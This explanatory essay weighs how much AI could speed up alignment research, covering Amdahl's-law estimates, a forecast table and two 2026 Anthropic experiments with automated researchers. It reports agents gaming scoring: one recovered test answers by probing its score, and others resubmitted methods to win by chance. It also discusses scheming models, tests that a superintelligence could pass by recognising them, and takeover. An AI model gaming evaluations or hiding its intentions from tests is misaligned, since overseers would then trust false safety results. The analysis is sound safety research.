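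Carlsmith gives some reasons to be less pessimistic. Philosophers often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments. He also thinks AI could do a great deal of empirical alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the AI's help. This would test whether people can get reliable answers from AI on a subject they can't judge themselves.

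The overall speedup depends on how much of alignment research is conceptual. Suppose AI doesn't help with the conceptual part but makes the rest ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, alignment research as a whole then goes 4 times as fast if a sixth of it is conceptual, and 2.5 times as fast if a third is. Greenblatt's two estimates for safety research are the same, though he didn't derive them this way.

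### A forecast for ten areas of research

One forecaster spent about a week trying to predict which areas of AI research would be the first to go ten times as fast. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI should speed up the area sooner. The weighted average was 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

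| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to check | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Progress depends on labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Work is engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Scheming AI is unlikely to sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
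| Plenty of papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

The two factors with the most weight almost cancel out. Capabilities research is much easier to check, but it also needs much more compute, which limits how much extra AI labour can speed it up. Together these factors account for 0.13 points of the gap, and most of the rest comes from insight, sabotage and commercial incentives. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the gap to 0.14 points, and doubling the weight on checking would widen it to 1.88.

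Individual areas show the same conflict. Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 on compute because it needs hardly any, but only 1.4 on ease of checking, and its total is the lowest of any area. Better algorithms for the first stage of training are easy to check but need a lot of compute, and their total is lower than that of three safety areas.

The scores are mostly judgement. The forecaster skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, and averaged personal ratings with those of three chatbots, giving the personal ratings about 63% of the weight. The forecaster is uncertain about the weights. The result is only a ranking, so a safety planner can't convert 5.21 and 6.45 into multipliers.

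The score for compute fits Carlsmith's impression that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. With four times the labour, a field that needed no compute could progress up to four times as fast, compared with 2.15 times for algorithms under Redwood Research's formula. This advantage would shrink if ordinary training produced scheming models, because researchers might then have to repeat the compute-intensive first stage of training many times to learn how to prevent scheming.

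A commenter on the forecast argued that alignment research will gain an advantage as AI becomes able to do longer tasks. Once AI can reliably do week-long tasks, capabilities researchers will need even longer ones to measure whether the next model is better, and each test will take a long time to run. Many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. The commenter granted that this doesn't apply to making training more efficient without changing the model's abilities, or to the first stage of training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text.

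The need for long experiments may slow alignment research, as it does capabilities research. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when AI works on its own for days. Researchers would then need many long runs to observe the misbehaviour, and many more to check whether they had fixed it.

### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show what AI can already do in alignment research when the results can be scored. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This imitates people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

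Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The experiment shows that a large automated search can get much further than a short human effort. We can't calculate a speed-up from it, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97.

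The results carried over only partly to other settings. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas, originally developed for a task about judging chat answers, on mathematics and programming. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly.

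The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent worked out the correct answers to the test by changing a single answer at a time and checking whether its score went up.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried something closer to everyday alignment work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

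For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't improve their ideas because they never saw how they performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts on each problem. Some of the human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's other abilities, a problem the researchers might have fixed after one trial run. Still, the agents did just as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea.

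These results held up better than those from April. For all ten problems, the agents' top methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the misbehaviour. One reason may be that the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise.

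Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how close it came in general.

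The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

### Who chooses the score?

In both experiments, people had already decided what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects companies to automate experimental alignment research soon, because it takes nearly the same skills as capabilities research. Designing good measures of alignment is closer to conceptual research and will probably take longer to automate. Cotton-Barratt would therefore put more effort into the measures than into automating the experiments. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar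 case for building more safety benchmarks, partly because delegating the work they cover would leave people more time for problems that no benchmark covers.

Some evidence suggests that agents are weaker at parts of alignment research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports an October study in which agents helped create benchmarks, but people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents also weren't good enough at finding where other AI systems had cheated, a skill that automated alignment research badly needs.

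Bad measurements do more harm in alignment research than in capabilities research. If capabilities researchers trust a misleading benchmark, the next model disappoints and the company tries again, but if alignment researchers trust one, the company may release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen even if none of the AIs doing the research were scheming.

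They expect AI to make mistakes that human reviewers miss. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Errors also become more dangerous when they have the same cause. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it only about 0.03% of the time. If they share one blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same AI designed them all, all five miss it 20% of the time. A company that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 600, even if it was right about how reliable each test was.

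Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too, but expect them to be worse with AI. Even if they are right, AI could still produce an enormous amount of alignment research quickly, and people might count it as decades of progress without being able to tell how much of it was right.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares and others argue instead that alignment needs serial research time. In a simplified example, Soares supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on these in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if researchers get all 900 years of the parallel work done in exchange.

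The numbers are invented, but the distinction between the two kinds of work is plausible. Many people can study the behaviour of existing models at once. Working out the right concepts for thinking about minds may be slower, because each idea builds on the one before. Soares thinks several fields advanced only when a new generation grew up with the old concepts and saw what was wrong with them.

AI would solve the long problems sooner only if it thought faster than people. A million AI researchers working at human speed would still need 25 years for each one. At 30 times human speed they would need ten months, which is just over the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C.

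Serial alignment work might speed up even more than capabilities research. If AIs think 30 times as fast as humans, research that consists only of thinking would go 30 times as fast, even if extra copies contributed nothing. Davidson and Houlden's simple formula gives a 15x speedup for algorithms.

The 30x speed-up requires that people not slow the work down by checking it. With 5% human checking, as in the Plan C example, it falls to about 12x, and each 25-year problem takes about two years. So the serial-time argument is weak if people trust fast AI to work unchecked, but it is still strong against plans in which people check every step.

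Speed also doesn't replace a new generation of researchers, since copies of one model have all learned the same concepts. In the August experiment, the agents tended to choose the approach most common in the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of the same idea. When Chen and colleagues made the agents reject unoriginal ideas, an AI judge rated the agents' methods as more original than the human ones. In the longer conversations, the more original method did much better than the usual one on one problem and worse on another. This suggests developers can get more variety from AI if they ask for it, but new training methods for a known problem are far easier to find than new concepts for a whole field.

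### No second try

According to *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, humanity could probably align superintelligence in a hundred years if it had unlimited retries, but even three hundred years would probably not be enough without them.

Scientists often agree on a wrong theory until the evidence forces them to give it up. Astronomers believed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope changed their minds. A wrong theory of how to align a superintelligence might go uncorrected until somebody built one, which would be too late.

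If this is right, a higher multiplier doesn't solve the problem. At 100 times the usual pace, three hundred years of research would take three years, but the resulting theory would still be untested.

Carlsmith thinks safer tests can provide useful evidence about whether a superintelligence would take over, though he agrees that nobody can safely test this by giving it the chance. Before handing a friend a knife, people can already be confident that the friend won't stab them. He also doubts that a superintelligence could take over as soon as it existed, so researchers might have time to study it while it was confined.

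The disagreement is about how far to trust evidence from weaker AI. The August experiment is mildly encouraging, because training methods found on small models also worked on larger ones. But the larger models were less than five times the size of the small ones, and none could have taken over the world. A superintelligence might behave well in every test because it knew it was being tested.

Smaller steps between models would help alignment research, because each new model would be more like the last and researchers could find their mistakes while AI was still too weak to make them fatal. Faster capabilities research tends to make the steps larger. At ten times the usual pace, a company that releases a new model every six months would make five years of progress between models. To keep the steps as small as they are now, it would have to train and test a new model about every 18 days.
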